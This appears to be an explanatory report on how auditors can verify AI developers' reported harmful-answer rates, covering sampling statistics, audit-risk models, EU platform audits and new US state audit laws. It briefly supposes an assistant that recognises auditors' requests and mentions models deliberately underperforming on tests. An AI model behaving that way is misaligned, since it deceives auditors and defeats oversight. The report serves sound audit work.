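| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
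| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 44% | 60% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% |

CAISI made all of these measurements. It built PortBench itself and keeps it private, so contamination can't have helped either model on that benchmark. It also committed to its whole set of benchmarks in advance, which makes it harder to argue that it picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. DeepSeek chose which results to feature in its own report, as developers routinely do. Such a selection can give too favourable an impression even when every figure is accurate.

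The scaffold remains a possible cause. GPQA-Diamond only requires a model to answer questions, so reproducing that score doesn't show that CAISI set up the agent tasks equally well. CAISI ran those tasks in a standard scaffold with fixed token limits. It acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, scaffold and token limits. Using the same limits for every model makes the comparison fairer, though some models may suit that scaffold better than others. The DeepSeek hacking score is also an estimate from part of the benchmark.

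CAISI is a US government body comparing a Chinese model with American ones, and its published evaluation includes no reply from DeepSeek. Rerunning PortBench and the hacking challenges with a larger token limit, in a scaffold that DeepSeek chooses, would show how much of the gap comes from CAISI's set-up.

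## From test result to audit conclusion

Recalculating the invented developer's 3.0% from a complete log settles whether the developer calculated it correctly. But the auditor can only estimate, with a margin of error, how often the assistant gives users harmful answers. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, discusses such margins in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*. Under that standard, an auditor who cannot justify accepting some uncertainty must examine all the data. An auditor cannot examine all the data from a live assistant.

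### Where the uncertainty comes from

| Source | Example from the invented audit | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | An assistant with a true rate of 5% gets a lucky sample and passes | More requests, if they aren't variants of the same few |
| Grader | An automated grader flags harmless answers or misses harmful ones | More answers labelled by people |
| Representativeness of the inputs | Role-play makes up 10% of users' harmful requests, but the auditor assumed 5% | Better data on what users send |
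| System identity | The auditor's accounts get stricter filters than other accounts | Server records, identity tests and ordinary accounts |
| Change over time | The developer loosens a filter a week after the test | Repeat tests and an expiry date |

The PCAOB calls the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion because only a sample was tested "sampling risk", and the risk of reaching one for any other reason "nonsampling risk". An example of the second is failing to recognise an error in an item the auditor examined, as a faulty grader does.

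Sending more requests reduces only the sampling risk. Four times as many independent requests halve the standard error. Lee and colleagues point out that as a test grows, the margin on a grader-corrected score comes to depend only on the number of human-labelled answers. In the invented audit, with 300 harmless and 100 harmful answers for checking the grader, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points after 630 requests and would still be about 0.9 points after a million. More requests also don't correct the error from using the wrong share of role-play requests.

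The PCAOB believes that good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible. This seems optimistic for AI tests, at least for now, because Li and colleagues found hidden faults in their own software.

An auditor misled by an unrepresentative sample may accept a false claim, which the PCAOB calls incorrect acceptance, or reject an accurate one, which it calls incorrect rejection. The PCAOB treats incorrect rejection as a problem of efficiency, because further work would ordinarily lead the auditor to the right answer. This reasoning holds only if the auditor does that work before publishing.

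### The audit risk model

Financial auditors combine these uncertainties with what they know about the company. PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines the parts:

- **Inherent risk** is how susceptible a claim is to a material error, before considering any controls.
- **Control risk** is the risk that the company's controls will fail to prevent or catch such an error in time.
- **Detection risk** is the risk that the auditor's own procedures will miss it.

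EU rules for auditing large online platforms use the same three components. Auditors often multiply them:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

Suppose the auditor of the invented assistant wants an audit risk of no more than 5%. The product is new and the developer benefits from a low figure, so the auditor puts inherent risk at 0.8. After testing the developer's review of its scoring, the auditor thinks those controls would catch a material error about half the time, which makes control risk 0.5. Detection risk can then be at most

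0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125, or 12.5%.

If the auditor relies on the fresh test alone to detect errors, an assistant with a true rate of 5% may pass up to 12.5% of the time. That test takes about 390 requests with a pass mark of 14. The agreed rule is stricter because it requires 95% confidence, which takes 630 requests with a pass mark of 22. It sets both inherent and control risk at 1, so the developer gets no credit for its controls.

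The PCAOB also splits detection risk between tests of individual items and other procedures, such as comparing a figure with related data. If comparing the 3.0% with user complaints would miss a material error half the time, the auditor could accept a fresh test that misses one up to 25% of the time. But users who ask for prohibited help and get it are unlikely to complain, so the auditor should probably give this comparison no weight.

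With an audit risk of 5%, more than 5% of accepted claims can be materially wrong. In 1,000 audits with the judged values above, 400 claims would contain a material error that the controls had missed, and the auditor would accept 50 of them. The auditor would also accept about 480 of the 600 accurate claims. So 50 of the 530 accepted claims, or 9%, would be materially wrong. With the stricter rule, the auditor would accept only 20 of the 400 claims with errors, and the share would fall to 4%.

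### How far to trust the model

The 0.8 and the 0.5 are judgements, and the audit conclusion depends on them. If the developer's controls were useless, the 0.5 would become 1, and the same 390-request test would leave an audit risk of 0.8 × 1 × 0.125, or 10%, twice the target. The PCAOB doesn't present its version of the model as a complete formula, and says only that some auditors find it useful for planning. It defends the model on the grounds that auditors make these judgements anyway when they decide how much evidence is enough, and that those who use the model prefer to make them explicit. Writing the judgements down also allows readers to dispute them.

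Another objection is that the factors are not independent. The PCAOB calls them "independent risks", but it defines the risk in the final test as the chance of missing an error that everything else has already missed. Multiplication works if the auditor estimates each factor that way, but not if the auditor estimates them separately and the checks behind them share a weakness. Suppose the developer's reviewers and the auditor use the same automated grader, which tends to pass harmful role-play. The auditor's test might miss 12.5% of material errors in general but half of those that got past the reviewers. Audit risk would then be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%.

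*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) examines this problem for AI agents. An auditor who uses the same model family as the audited system may share its faults. Even a simple checking program can inherit them if it reads the same records through the same connection. The paper grades an audit on who the auditor is, what the auditor's tools share with the system, and where the evidence comes from, and the lowest of the three grades is the audit's overall grade. A regulator's audit would get zero if the auditor ran the company's own model on the company's own logs. This rule is harsher than multiplying risks, because strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. It suits cases where the auditor may face someone trying to deceive them, who needs only one weak point.

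AI auditors also have no track record from which to estimate the factors. Accountants have decades of experience with how often stock figures are wrong, but nobody has comparable data on refusal rates. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) treats model risk management as the most mature discipline of this kind, but notes that US bank regulators' guidance on it excludes generative and agentic AI. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) calls for auditors to be able to quantify the uncertainty attached to each criterion they test, but leaves learning from established forms of auditing to future work.

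The simplest reply to all three objections is to set inherent and control risk at 1 and rely on the test alone. In the invented audit, this requires 240 more requests and removes two numbers that the auditor can't defend. That seems worthwhile unless each answer needs hours of expert time. The auditor should still test the controls, because the results help explain any difference and show whether the log is reliable.

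Setting those two factors at 1 doesn't deal with nonsampling risk, which the PCAOB assumes to be negligible in its formula. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the invented test has a flaw that would hide a material error, such as an assistant that recognises the auditor's requests. Detection risk is then

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%,

even with 630 requests. No sample size could bring it below 10%. An auditor who suspects a flaw of this kind would do better to spend the remaining budget investigating it than to send more requests.

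### The result of the invented audit

The auditor sends the 630 requests to version 4.2 of the assistant. Experts read every answer and label 19 (3.0%) as harmful. An automated grader flags 29 of the same answers, and correcting that count for the grader's known error rates also gives about 3.0%.

Whether this is enough to accept the claim depends on how the auditor wrote the requests. If all 630 are independent, they count in full. If they are 63 families of ten variants, with the design effect of 2.8 found earlier, they count as only 225 independent requests. The table gives the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true rate in each case. The auditor can accept the claim only if the limit is below 5.0%.

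| Scoring | 630 independent requests | 63 families of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Experts read every answer | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Automated grader, checked on 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful answers | 4.9% | 6.4% |
| Automated grader, checked on 300 harmless and 100 harmful answers | 5.1% | 6.4% |

These limits come from the full formula that Lee and colleagues recommend, which slightly adjusts the counts before calculating the margin. Without those adjustments, the 4.9% would be 4.7%.

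If the requests are independent and experts score the answers, the auditor accepts the reported 3.0%. If the requests come in families, the auditor can't draw a conclusion from the same 19 harmful answers, because the true rate could be above 5.0%. The pass mark for 63 families would have been about 16 harmful answers instead of 22. Uncertainty about the grader raises the limits in both columns.

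The choice of formula matters when a limit is this close to the threshold. An ordinary bell-curve interval would put the limit for the families at 4.9% with expert scoring, and the claim would pass. The auditor should therefore specify the formula in the plan.

Some requests may never get an answer. The PCAOB's practical rule is to count all items the auditor can't examine as errors and see whether the conclusion changes. If three of the 630 independent requests had gone unanswered, the worst case would be 22 harmful answers and the assistant would still pass. With four, the auditor would have to find out what happened to them, perhaps from the server records.

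If the result is inconclusive, the auditor may want to send more requests. If the rate stays at 3.0%, about 95 families, or 950 requests, would bring the upper limit just below 5.0%. But adding requests only after a disappointing result raises the chance of accepting a false claim. The plan should allow for this from the start, either by using a sequential test or by limiting the chance of wrongly accepting the claim to 2.5% at each of two planned analyses.

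### Confirmed, contradicted or inconclusive

An auditor can draw one of three conclusions about a reported average. The counts below are for 630 independent requests that experts have scored.

| Conclusion | What the evidence shows, with 95% confidence | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The true rate is below 5.0% | 22 or fewer |
| Contradicted | The true rate is above 5.0% | 42 or more |
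| Inconclusive | Neither | 23 to 41 |

The range of inconclusive results is wide. If the true rate were 6%, twice the published figure, the test would be inconclusive nearly three-quarters of the time. Readers may take "we could not confirm the claim" as a polite way of calling it false, or as a minor technicality, so the auditor should always give the estimate and its limits alongside that statement.

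The PCAOB treats close results in financial audits similarly. If an auditor can tolerate $50,000 of error in an account and projects $10,000 of error from a sample, the risk that the true error exceeds $50,000 may be acceptably low. If the projected error is just under $50,000, that risk may be too high.

The auditor of the invented assistant could word the conclusions like this.

**Confirmed (19 harmful answers, independent requests):**

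> In our opinion, the reported rate of 3.0% does not understate the true rate by 2.0 percentage points or more. This opinion applies to single-message requests in English for prohibited help, in the mix that users send, to version 4.2 of the assistant on the public website. We tested 630 requests from September 7 to 25, 2026, and estimate the rate at 3.0%, with a 95% upper limit of 4.4%. This opinion expires on December 24, 2026, or when the developer changes the model, system prompt, filters or routing, whichever comes first.

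**Contradicted (45 harmful answers, independent requests):**

> In our opinion, the reported rate of 3.0% understates the true rate by more than 2.0 percentage points for the same requests, system and dates. We estimate the true rate at 7.1%, with a 95% lower limit of 5.5%. This conclusion expires on the same terms.

**Inconclusive (19 harmful answers, 63 families):**

> We could neither confirm nor contradict the reported rate of 3.0% for the same requests, system and dates. Our estimate is also 3.0%, but its 95% upper limit is 5.6%, above the 5.0% agreed in advance, because many requests were variants of one another. These figures expire on the same terms.

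In a real report, each sentence would repeat the full scope and dates, since people will quote sentences on their own. "In our opinion" expresses reasonable assurance, so the auditor should use it only if the rest of the evidence, including the checks on the system's identity, is strong enough.

The margins in these sentences cover only chance in the selection of requests and in the assistant's answers. The report should also state which other uncertainties a margin includes and which the auditor handled by assumption. Fiedler does this for a study of graders. He lists the uncertainties his intervals cover, such as that from the limited number of human labels, and says that applying the results beyond the test questions requires assuming that those questions represent a broader population. The invented audit report might say that the auditor relied on the developer's data for the share of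 role-play and on the developer's server records for the version and filters.

A test can also be inconclusive because the company refused access to something the auditor needed, and a larger sample won't fix that. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with a fair process for settling disputes. They also want the report to list anything the auditor excluded, with the reasons. Companies should be able to correct factual errors in a draft, and the auditor should keep a record of their responses. If a company publishes only a summary, the auditor should attest that it is fair.

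### When the conclusion expires

People read an AI audit to learn how the system behaves now, whereas an audit of last year's accounts describes a period that has ended. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, warn that a system that keeps learning may respond differently to the same input after an audit, so its accuracy may have changed by the time people rely on it. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, expect findings about a model's behaviour to lose value fastest, because jailbreaks, prompting methods and the models themselves keep changing. They expect findings about logging and access controls to last longer, and findings about who makes decisions to last longest.

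The 90-day validity period in the invented conclusion is a judgement. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major model releases occur roughly every 110 days, so a conclusion valid for a year could easily still be in force after the model it describes has been replaced.

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification" so that findings lapse when their conditions change. After a change, the auditor would flag or downgrade a finding until somebody has reviewed it. Companies would tell auditors about changes in advance. Information security and aviation already use versions of this, but AI companies may change their systems far more often, and nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new audit. For a reported average, auditors could start with the tolerable difference. A change matters if it could plausibly raise the invented assistant's rate by two percentage points,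 as a new filter could.

The auditor can also run a small test each month, for example by sending the invented assistant 100 fresh requests and raising an alarm if eight or more draw harmful answers. If the true rate were 3%, about 1% of these tests would raise a false alarm. If a broken filter raised the rate to 10%, the test would detect the change about 79% of the time, but it would detect a rise to 5% only 13% of the time. The monthly test can therefore give early warning of a serious fault, but it can't extend the original conclusion past its expiry date.

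### The four AI Assurance Levels

The invented audit covers one figure for one product, but Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of whole companies. The costs are their estimates, which they call very uncertain. The last column gives their expectations in January 2026.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor still assumes | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
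| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions and settings, with some internal information | Most of what the company says is true | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper technical access, internal documents and interviews | The areas sampled are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
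| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; verification of hardware and unannounced inspections | Nobody has a completely new way of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

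Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most advanced AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those closest to the frontier. They concede that AAL-1 wouldn't count as an audit under some standards in other fields. They intend AAL-4 for purposes as demanding as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. The four levels don't correspond to accountants' limited and reasonable assurance, despite the similar names.

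AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They reproduce a sample of the company's internal evaluations to check that staff ran them as described. They also test whether the model they are examining is the one users get, look for signs that it deliberately underperforms on tests, and carry out extensive red teaming. They can see samples of training and testing logs, and can remove the model's safeguards and examine them. They also compare release checklists and decision records with what staff say in interviews.

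Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to detect careless safety work, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined, basic security failures, and selective reporting of favourable evaluations. They don't expect it to detect problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, long-running concealment, secret training runs or sophisticated fraud.

The limits of sampling apply to evaluations as well as to requests. If a company has 40 internal evaluations, four of them seriously wrong, auditors who reproduce ten at random will miss all four about 30% of the time. If the company chose the ten, it could make sure the auditors missed all four. An auditor at this level should therefore choose the evaluations at random, or start with those that matter most for safety, and report how many evaluations there were in total.

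In Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-2 conclusion, the auditor reports having independently reproduced the company's capability evaluations and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. A reader would also want to know how many evaluations the auditor reproduced, how close the results were, and what difference would have counted as a failure. The assurance level describes the kinds of error the auditor could have found, but it doesn't supply those numbers. The tolerable difference and the margin show how large an error in a particular figure could have gone unnoticed.

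The invented audit doesn't fit neatly into any of the levels. Checking the server records and confirming the assistant's identity are typical of AAL-2, but the auditor learned nothing about the company's other models, its security or its internal use of AI. Sending ten times as many requests would narrow the margin of error on the 3.0%, but the auditor would still learn nothing about those areas.

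## What laws require and what auditors have done so far

The hypothetical developer agreed to let an auditor test its assistant, but few real companies are legally required to allow anything similar. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has the fullest rules so far. It requires search engines and online platforms, such as social networks and shops, to hire an independent auditor at least once a year if they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The DSA doesn't regulate AI models as such, but auditors of these services face a similar problem because recommender systems also behave differently for different users and change over time.

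### The EU's rules for platform audits

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. It defines a "test" as a measurement, experiment or other check, including a check of an algorithmic system, that the auditor uses to assess compliance. A "substantive analytical procedure" is a method of assessing information, such as a system's logs, to infer either compliance or the risk of a wrong audit conclusion.

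The Commission uses these terms differently from accountants. Accountants distinguish tests of controls from substantive procedures by what the auditor wants to learn. The Commission's distinction depends on what the auditor does, so a "test" can examine either a control or the system itself. Sending requests to the invented assistant would be a test, while recalculating the 3.0% from the log would probably be a substantive analytical procedure. The term "substantive procedures" in a DSA audit report therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the auditor tried out the system.

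The articles make some procedures compulsory and leave others to the auditor.

| What the auditor examines | Substantive analytical procedures | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's internal controls for each obligation | Always | Always |
| Compliance with the obligation itself, including by algorithmic systems | Always | If the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers tests necessary |

Reasonable doubts can come from the auditor's own scepticism, outside reports or events during the audit. An auditor who finds the platform's documents convincing could therefore finish the audit without testing how the system behaves.

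The European Commission goes further in the preamble, which helps readers interpret the articles but doesn't create duties of its own. The Commission writes that audits of algorithmic systems should include tests, such as independently reproducing accuracy indicators, running the system in a simulated environment, and testing the live system with adversarial inputs. For chat functions built on large language models, the auditor should first assess the platform's controls, then choose tests based on how strong those controls are.

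One article comes close to requiring auditors to check a reported average. When the DSA requires a platform to publish information, the auditor must assess whether that information is free from material error or omission. A published error rate for automated content moderation would be a natural example.

The platform must give the auditor access to its data, IT systems, testing environments, staff and premises without undue delay, along with any help the auditor needs to carry out tests. It must also hand over all present and past measurements of the indicators it uses to monitor compliance, so the auditor of the invented assistant could see whether the 3.0% was the only result or the best of several. The definition of a misstatement includes errors in a testing environment that the platform provides, which would seem to cover a test copy with stricter filters than the live product.

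The planning rules resemble those in the invented audit. Before carrying out any procedures, the auditor analyses inherent, control and detection risk for each obligation, chooses the methods and sets a materiality threshold, in words or numbers. Inherent risk is the risk that the platform breaks the rule, given the kind of service it runs. The audit report has to describe this plan and any later changes. The regulation contains no formula for combining the three risks and no maximum for the result.

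The auditor must choose the sample size and sampling method without interference from the platform, aim to minimise detection risk, and justify the choice in the report. The sample must be representative and take account of changes to the service, personalisation, and groups such as minors. The preamble suggests either sampling each group created by personalisation separately or stating a margin of error and explaining why it is acceptable. Neither the articles nor the preamble sets a minimum sample size or a numerical confidence level.

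The auditor then reaches one of three conclusions on each obligation, with reasonable assurance:

- **Positive:** the platform complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the platform complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends improvements that don't affect the conclusion.
- **Negative:** the platform did not comply.

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the DSA's obligations negative. Auditors can't choose "inconclusive", but if they can't reach reasonable assurance, they have to explain why in the report. In the invented audit, the auditor would have to give such an explanation after finding 23 to 41 harmful answers in 630.

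To keep audits independent, the European Commission warns platforms against using auditors who also provide them with other services, such as testing a moderation system for the platform's internal purposes. If lawmakers applied a similar rule to AI developers, it might exclude the specialist firms that already test their models before release, and those firms have much of the relevant expertise.

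### What the first auditors did

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares four audit reports from the first wave, published in late 2024. Two accounting firms did the audits. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The comparison covers three sets of DSA rules. Users must be able to change how a platform recommends content to them (Articles 27(3) and 38). Platforms must not show minors advertising based on profiling (Article 28(2)), and they must not show anyone advertising based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health or political opinions (Article 26(3)).

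| Platform and auditor | Control over recommendations | Profiling of minors | Sensitive data in advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | Compared the system's outputs before and after changing the options | Reported validating that YouTube sorts minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figure | Found that advertisers have no option to target sensitive categories |
| Facebook and Instagram (EY) | Checked that the options were available and easy to reach | Accepted the age that users state; Meta's approach was to remove advertising for users identified as minors | Noted that the data controller was contractually responsible for the data in a campaign |
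| TikTok (KPMG) | Could not get enough evidence that the options worked throughout the period | Left age determination unexamined because of proceedings by the European Commission | Tested that the system blocks advertisements containing banned keywords |

The auditors clearly observed how a system behaved in only two of these cases, YouTube's recommendations and TikTok's keyword filter. Both tests were narrow. Comparing YouTube's outputs before and after a change shows that the options affect recommendations, but the auditors didn't measure how much. Blocking banned words on TikTok doesn't stop an advertiser from reaching people with a particular illness through their viewing habits.

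EY checked the recommendation options on Facebook and Instagram and established that users could find the setting. That does not show whether changing the setting altered what they saw, and a platform's own description may not show it either. Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research on the explanations TikTok gives for its recommendations. Accounts that had never posted a comment got the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos they saw. An auditor who checked only that the explanations appeared would have missed this error.

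The study also found that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted that it couldn't assess something, while the other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. The regulation reserves "negative" for cases in which the auditor is reasonably sure that the platform broke the rule. If the study is right, this is a problem for both TikTok and readers because it makes inconclusive results look like failed tests.

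But this pattern rests on a single KPMG report, and TikTok may have differed from the other platforms in ways unrelated to its auditor's candour. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, so EY's confidential annexes may well contain the missing accuracy figures for YouTube. They couldn't check whether the auditors had done what they described. They also didn't interview the auditors, whose non-disclosure agreements might have made that impossible, so the study lacks EY's and KPMG's own reasons for their choices. One company owns both Facebook and Instagram and may run them with similar controls, which would explain their nearly identical reports more simply than Solarova and colleagues' view that the method was too coarse.

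### Samples of 25

Auditors also differ in how they sample. In *Doing Audits Right*, Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) examined 19 early DSA reports, of which some were platforms' own risk assessments and others were audits. EY gave the most detail about sample sizes. If an event, such as a platform handling a complaint, happened more than 250 times, EY examined 25 cases. Otherwise it examined 10% of cases, with a minimum of five. It checked each case for a required attribute, such as whether the platform had handled the complaint correctly. If any of the 25 cases lacked that attribute, EY examined at least 15 more.

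A sample of 25 can't rule out a fairly high error rate. If all 25 cases are correct, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 11.3%.

If 5% of all cases were wrong, an auditor would find no errors in a sample of 25 about 28% of the time. Extending the sample to 40 after finding one error doesn't improve the upper limit on the error rate, because one error in 40 cases gives a limit of about 11.3%, the same as none in 25. It also lets worse platforms pass more often. If the auditor accepts either no errors in 25 cases or one error in the first 25 followed by none in the next 15, a platform with a true error rate of 11.3% would pass nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%.

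Samples this small suit automated controls better than systems whose behaviour varies. A sample's precision depends very little on the size of the population, so EY had no statistical reason to examine more cases just because a platform is huge. But the EU has 24 official languages, and 25 cases spread evenly across them would be about one per language.

The other firms disclosed less about how they set their sample sizes. KPMG selected cases at random and took more where it judged the risk to be higher. Deloitte combined statistical sampling with selection by judgement, and referred to unnamed mathematical models for choosing the sample size. In its audit of the online shop Zalando, Deloitte tested 16 notices against a 30-day limit for replying. Even if all 16 had met the limit, up to 17% of notices could have missed it.

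Some platforms disclosed more about their statistical methods than their auditors did. Sekwenz and colleagues single out Snapchat's own risk assessment as the best example. It describes daily random samples, confidence intervals and a margin of error of 5%. YouTube has people review random samples to estimate how much violating material its automated systems miss, but it doesn't give the sample size.

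When the sample is drawn matters as much as its size. Sekwenz and colleagues distinguish samples of content as users upload it, which show what moderators have to deal with, from samples of what remains after moderation, which show what users see. Samples of the second kind can't reveal wrongful removals because they contain none of the posts that moderators removed. An auditor of an AI assistant can likewise sample either what the model writes or what gets through the filters.

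Sekwenz and colleagues propose a method for judging whether posts are illegal or break a platform's rules, which reasonable people often disagree about. They recommend drawing samples to suit each risk and having at least two trained people classify every item using a written codebook. A supervisory team of experts would settle disagreements. The invented audit uses a similar scoring procedure.

### Testing with simulated users

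Solarova and colleagues want auditors to supplement traditional audits with what they call algorithmic auditing. The auditor creates accounts, makes them behave like particular kinds of user, and records and analyses how the platform responds. Software can run the accounts for weeks, so the auditor can see whether a setting keeps working as the system learns from new behaviour. Solarova and colleagues still consider traditional audits essential for matters such as governance and security, which simulated users can't reveal.

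Their example is a test of whether a platform profiles minors for advertising:

1. Create two groups of accounts that differ only in age, one aged 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25.
2. Give both groups the same mix of interests, such as beauty, gaming and fitness, and the same spread of genders and EU countries.
3. Build up a viewing history by searching for and watching videos on each account's topic.
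4. Use every account for up to an hour a day over 20 days.
5. Count the advertisements that match each account's interests.
6. Conclude that the platform profiles minors unless they see significantly fewer matching advertisements than adults do.

The last step is flawed because the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the platform profiles minors, just as it doesn't confirm the invented 3.0%. Suppose 30% of advertisements match the interests of adult accounts because of profiling, and 20% match those of minors by coincidence. With 100 independent advertisements in each group, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about half the time. The rest of the time, the auditor would wrongly accuse the platform of profiling minors. With a very large sample, the auditor could make the opposite mistake and clear a platform that profiled minors slightly less than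 adults.

A better test would compare minors' accounts with each other. The auditor could have some accounts watch gaming videos and others watch beauty videos, then have both groups watch the same new videos. If the gaming accounts then saw more gaming advertisements, their viewing history would be the likely reason. Both groups need to watch the same new videos because a platform can show a gaming advertisement beside a gaming video without profiling anyone.

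Solarova and colleagues also acknowledge that auditors need separate software for each platform, that simulated users are still much simpler than real ones, and that a recent study found such audits hard to replicate. Testing an AI assistant with single messages is easier because the auditor doesn't have to build up a history for every account. Auditors would face some of the same problems again with an assistant that remembers earlier conversations.

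### What the law asks of AI developers

Most laws for developers of the most advanced AI rely on disclosure. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups together California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and portions of the EU's AI Act. These laws generally require developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them, through documents such as model cards and incident reports.

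Illinois became the first US state to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result.

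The Act's audit provisions require the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's main section, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Most of that work is a test of controls, and the provisions don't mention testing a model. A developer could satisfy much of the main section by publishing a safety framework, following it and summarising its risk assessments before each release.

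An auditor could still argue that the Act sometimes makes direct testing necessary. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessment results in a machine-readable form meant to help others verify their claims. The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The audit covers compliance with the whole section, so if a developer reported that its model almost never helped with biological weapons, the auditor would have a good reason to check that result by testing the model.

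The developer might argue that the Act gives the auditor access only to "all materials reasonably necessary", and that a model isn't a material. The wording partly supports this, because the Act's only example of materials is unredacted versions of published documents, and the security restrictions it lets developers impose concern things like taking notes and reading on the premises. An auditor who expects to test a model should therefore get that right written into the contract. The auditor can also test the public version of a product, but couldn't test unreleased models this way and would have trouble sending harmful requests from ordinary accounts.

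Even then, the audit would leave out most reported averages. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The invented 3.0% covers every use the developer prohibits, so only a small part of it would relate to catastrophic risk.

Illinois also expects auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". In American accounting, that phrase refers to standards for auditing financial statements, which contain nothing specific about choosing prompts or grading answers. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column in an accountants' trade publication, Bramwell (2026) complains that the statute calls for a profession that doesn't exist. Accountants know how to plan an audit and stay independent, and evaluation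 specialists know how to test models, but few organisations do both.

Other states are trying to create that profession. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (October 2026) describes new laws in California and Virginia. It was published by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of these measures. California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verifiers of AI. The state's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how to license them.

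| Law | Independent audit | Direct testing by the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2024/436, for large platforms | Every year | Required if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers it necessary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Every year from 2028 | Not mentioned in the audit provisions |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards for verifiers and a register of auditors | Likely to depend on the standards that the working groups set |
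| Virginia HB 797 | A study of how to license auditors | Likely to depend on later legislation |

California's working groups could settle much of what Illinois left open by requiring auditors to test a minimum number of new inputs, or to explain in the report why they relied on documents alone. The second option would add little work and would let readers tell which audits tested the system directly.

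### Voluntary reviews and reproduced results

Developers can also invite outside reviewers when no law requires it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning outside reviews of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommended that companies themselves assess whether they would adhere to their frameworks.

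Homewood and colleagues distinguish these compliance reviews from audits of AI systems and from reviews of whether a framework is good enough. Like a test of controls, a compliance review could leave the 3.0% figure in the invented example unchecked. The company chooses among three versions of the review, and its choice affects how much the reviewer could learn about the system.

| Version | Reviewer | Sources of information |
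|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | A Big Four accounting firm | How the company says it governs itself, such as public documents and organisation charts |
| More ambitious | A Big Four firm with an evaluation firm | The same, plus internal procedures and staff interviews |
| Comprehensive | A Big Four firm with subject experts | All of these, plus how procedures work in practice and technical information about the models and infrastructure |

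Only the comprehensive version includes technical information, so a company could truthfully say it had an independent review even if nobody examined a model. Even the technical information might consist of code and monitoring records rather than new tests.

Companies have a serious security reason to restrict auditors' access. Homewood and colleagues cite research that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. This concern is strongest for model weights and internal documents, and much weaker for tests through the public interface, where the auditor sees only what any customer could see. A company that refuses to share its weights can still agree to a fresh test of its live product.

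Some outsiders have already reproduced developers' results without an audit law. CAISI matched published scores for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro while checking its own set-up. This was not an audit of either company's internal evaluations, which would also have required CAISI to know which tests the company had run but not published.
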